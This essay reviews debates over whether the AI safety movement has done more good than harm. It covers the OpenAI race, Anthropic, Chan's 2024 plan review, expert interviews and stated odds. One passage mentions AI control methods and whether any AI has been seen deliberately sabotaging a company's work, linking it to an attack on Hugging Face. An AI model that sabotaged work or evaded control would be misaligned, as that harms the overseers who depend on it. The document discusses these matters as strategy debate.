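Ngo's charge is not clearly hindsight bias, because Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, described much of the problem days after Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. Hoffman argued that OpenAI made things worse whether or not its research was relevant to superintelligence. If it was relevant, a second strong laboratory would make an arms race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing the results would help less careful groups catch up. If it wasn't, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from the groups working on alignment. He had spoken to many people who worried about AI, and none would say that they themselves thought OpenAI, as first conceived, was a good idea.

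Several readers disagreed at the time. One pointed out that Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu also had large research groups, so there was no two-way race to start. Another thought OpenAI's influence was tiny compared with AlphaGo's, since that DeepMind program had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol and alarmed governments in Asia. Others said that OpenAI's researchers were open in name only, and that people would take safety more seriously from an organisation that also built powerful AI.

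The readers were right about openness, since OpenAI soon stopped publishing its most capable models in full. Hoffman was right about competition, although he had thought it more likely that OpenAI and DeepMind were not working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence. The warning shows that an outsider in 2017 could foresee the race as a serious possibility, but not that OpenAI's founders should have treated it as certain.

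### Could the movement have done better?

The commenter who told Ngo that no better course may have been feasible, because capabilities were easier to advance than safety, added that the founders of AI companies would always be people who either doubted the danger or thought they should win the race. On this view, the movement's record was bound to look bad.

This explains why capabilities moved faster than alignment in the world at large, but not why alignment researchers themselves worked on capabilities, which some people chose not to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept its research private by default, and Kulveit's group published none of its ideas. It's harder to say whether enough people could have done the same. One forum writer replied to Ngo that safety-minded staff may have been too few to win arguments inside the companies. By 2024 and 2025, the writer added, a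 joint promise not to race would also have had to cover Meta and xAI, whose models were close behind the leaders'.

A second defence is that the movement put a safety-minded company at the front of the field. A commenter thought that Anthropic had done better alignment research than whichever company would otherwise have taken its place, and that it would probably support a pause. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT. But he thinks its supporters reason in a circle, trusting the company to use its power well and then using that trust to justify whatever it does to gain more. He would feel much better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs on alignment.

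Marks offered better evidence by comparing today's AI with ways it could have been worse. Many systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read and monitor. AI causes far less havoc than it could. It might also have become good only at tasks that a computer can score automatically, and useless for safety research. Marks thinks these advantages probably owe a lot to the decision to build on language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than people expected, but thought this was mainly luck.

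The two sides should at least judge the researchers' harms and benefits by the same standard. Anyone who blames safety researchers for making language models arrive sooner also has to credit them with whatever makes those models safer than the alternatives. It is harder to hold them responsible for the earlier arrival while attributing the safer features to luck.

### Chan's review of the 2024 plan

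Lawrence Chan reviewed a single plan rather than the movement's whole history. The first part of *Have we already lost* describes the strategy as he understood it in mid-2024. The community would buy time, mainly through responsible scaling policies. Meanwhile, developers would build AI strong enough to speed up research but weak enough for people to control. Researchers would then use its work to solve the remaining technical and political problems. This last step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. One reader objected that this was the plan of one cluster of organisations, and that others had deliberately maintained different plans.

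His second part lists what went wrong:

- Companies' promises to stop at dangerous thresholds seem unlikely to hold.
- AI progressed fast enough that he can't rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028.
- Several ambitious research programmes, including attempts to understand the inner workings of AI systems in detail, had produced no major success.
- The new American government opposed AI safety by name.
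- By his estimate, Anthropic now employed most of the community's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024 its share had been the largest of any organisation, but less than half.

The plan for a leading company to have time to spare for safety required concentrating people at Anthropic, so Chan counts this as harm only if the company is wrong about important questions or profit distorts its judgement. A reader thought he exaggerated the concentration, since there are many independent organisations.

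In the third part, Chan explains why he still thinks the community has not lost. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, and government safety institutes have survived. Researchers' improvised control methods still worked on more capable models than some people had expected. *Have we already lost* also lists as a hopeful sign that nobody had yet seen an AI coherently pursue goals of its own or deliberately sabotage a company's work. Chan wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face, which isn't a clear example of either behaviour but makes his optimism about control harder to share.

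Chan does not estimate whether the movement has done more good than harm, but his review is useful for that question because he wrote down the plan's assumptions and checked them one at a time. An evaluator can do this without having to imagine what the world would be like if the movement didn't exist.

### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* reports many mistakes named by the specialists McLean interviewed for his 2024 series, including too much abstract argument, insularity, alarming messages that put people off, closeness to the leading AI companies, and neglect of policy. Some interviewees thought that calling for a pause was a mistake. One of the 17, Adam Gleave, thought it quite possible that the community's record had been harmful for the world.

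A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, another part of the series, suggested that the list comes from two groups complaining about each other. One group wants the movement to be less theoretical, insular and extreme, and to stop demanding a pause, while the other wants it to be more independent of the companies and more active in politics. This was a guess, since McLean did not report the answers in a way that would reveal such groups.

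If the guess is right, the complaints shouldn't be added together, because what one expert calls a mistake may be what another wanted more of. Seventeen experts naming seven mistakes would then be weaker evidence of failure than it may sound. For example, following the first group's advice would have brought the movement closer to mainstream researchers, and Ngo thinks that closeness did much of the damage.

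### Being right about AI

The case for the movement often starts with its predictions. In 2026 a former journalist described attending an effective altruism conference in 2015 and writing an article that dismissed its obsession with AI. He now thinks it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. People he met there had expected AI to become enormously important when most computer scientists did not. In late 2024, others from the same community, such as Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, forecast AI's development in 2025 very accurately, erring mainly by underestimating AI companies' revenue. The journalist now takes the community's strange predictions much more seriously.

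He works for the community's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, but his admission counts against his own earlier judgement, and the forecasts are on record. A sceptic replied that the movement had been right about how fast AI would advance but had not clearly changed how dangerous it was. The sceptic argued that companies would have studied how to make AI reliable anyway, since customers don't want a product they can't trust, and that films had already made the idea of rogue AI familiar. A defender said that government safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR and training programmes for researchers would have come later, or not at all, without effective altruists. These are all steps towards reducing risk, but the sceptic questioned whether they had reduced it.

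Foresight may even have made the movement more dangerous. People who understood early that larger models would keep improving were in the best position to build them, and several did. Being right made the movement's effect larger, but it doesn't show whether that effect was good or bad.

### Holding people to account

The former journalist concluded that people should trust this community more, while Ngo wants their trust to be conditional. He wants individuals to ask influential people for honest public accounts of what happened, and to use the answers when deciding whom to work for, fund or associate with. He doesn't propose a tribunal, because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough.

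Ngo also suggests that people publish the cruxes behind their major choices under their own names, and later say openly when events have disproved them or their reasons have changed. For example, he thinks that if Amodei had said publicly that he meant Anthropic not to push capabilities forward, employees and outsiders could have reacted when it began to do so. Ngo wants people to choose as if for everyone in a similar position. Fewer would then join a company they distrust in order to reduce its harm, because they would have to want everyone with the same excuse to join too. And he thinks people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power.

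By these standards, Christiano deserves some credit for defending his RLHF work in public, though Ngo finds the defence one-sided. Marks did what Ngo asks by naming the finding that would make him rethink his career. Ngo says most of the other people who shaped the field have published nothing comparable.

The proposal depends on people being free to withhold their labour and support. If Chan is right that Anthropic employs most of the community's talent, many of the people best placed to judge the company depend on it for their income. Ngo concedes that he has a similar problem, since he recommends sacrifice after earning some of his money and reputation at OpenAI. Kulveit doubts that most people can keep giving up status and income for long, and expects them to rationalise the better-paid choice as harmless. Ngo replies that a few leaders who behave well would make such sacrifices easier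 for others.

### The stated odds

Very few people have put a number on the movement's record, and those who give any verdict are often judging different things:

| Person | Subject | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schmied | AI safety work so far | About 60 percent likely to be net positive, held very loosely |
| Karnofsky | How reliably safety work does good, including his own | Worse than 51 to 49 |
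| Gleave | The community's record | Quite possibly harmful |
| Chan | Whether the community has already lost | No |
| Ngo | Whether speeding up AI was bad | No confident view |

Schmied quotes Karnofsky as expecting the odds to approach "50+ε%", or barely better than even, as people learn about considerations they had missed. Schmied wrote his list of harms because he sensed overconfidence in the community and feared it would make people too eager to act.

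The probability that the net effect is good doesn't measure how large the good or the harm would be. If the chance of good is 60 percent, the movement was beneficial on average as long as the possible harm is less than 1.5 times the possible good (0.6 divided by 0.4). At 51 to 49, the limit is about 1.04 times. So Karnofsky's case for working on AI safety fails if the possible harm is much larger than the possible good, while Schmied's still holds if the harm is moderately larger. Neither of them says how large the good and the harm are, and Ngo's history is mostly evidence about the size of the harm.

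### Effects nobody has thought of

Anthony DiGiovanni thinks even odds like these express too much confidence. His argument came up when Schmied explained why he had left two exotic possibilities off his list: that our choices might be linked to those of similar minds elsewhere without any causal connection, and that we might live in a simulation built for a purpose. Schmied thought that whatever is good in our world would also tend to be good if these possibilities were taken into account.

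DiGiovanni replied that nobody can extrapolate in this way from the small, biased sample of known effects. An attempt to cooperate with distant minds might lead them to help us in ways that backfire. When Schmied asked why he should expect their efforts to backfire if he didn't expect ours to, DiGiovanni asked why he should expect either to do good.

Evaluators usually assume that the effects they don't know about average zero, because unknown benefits and harms should cancel out. DiGiovanni's reasoning implies that this assumption is unjustified. Suppose the known effects reduce risk by 0.2 percentage points, and all anyone can say about the unknown effects is that they average somewhere between a reduction of one point and an increase of one point. The expected total then lies between a reduction of 1.2 points and an increase of 0.8, so evaluators can't tell whether the movement has reduced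 or increased risk. Better evidence about RLHF or ChatGPT would make the estimate of the known effects more precise, but it wouldn't settle that question.

Schmied still thought people could make reasonable guesses, but he admitted that he had no quick refutation and would need time to explain his disagreement properly. He could add that the argument applies equally to giving up safety work or opposing it, so it gives nobody a reason to stop. The main lesson for evaluators is to distrust their own confidence, as Schmied and Karnofsky already do.

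The movement's history is a partial test of how well people can guess its effects. More than five years before ChatGPT, Hoffman named one of the largest effects, a race between laboratories, as a possible harm. But he thought it the less likely of his two possibilities.
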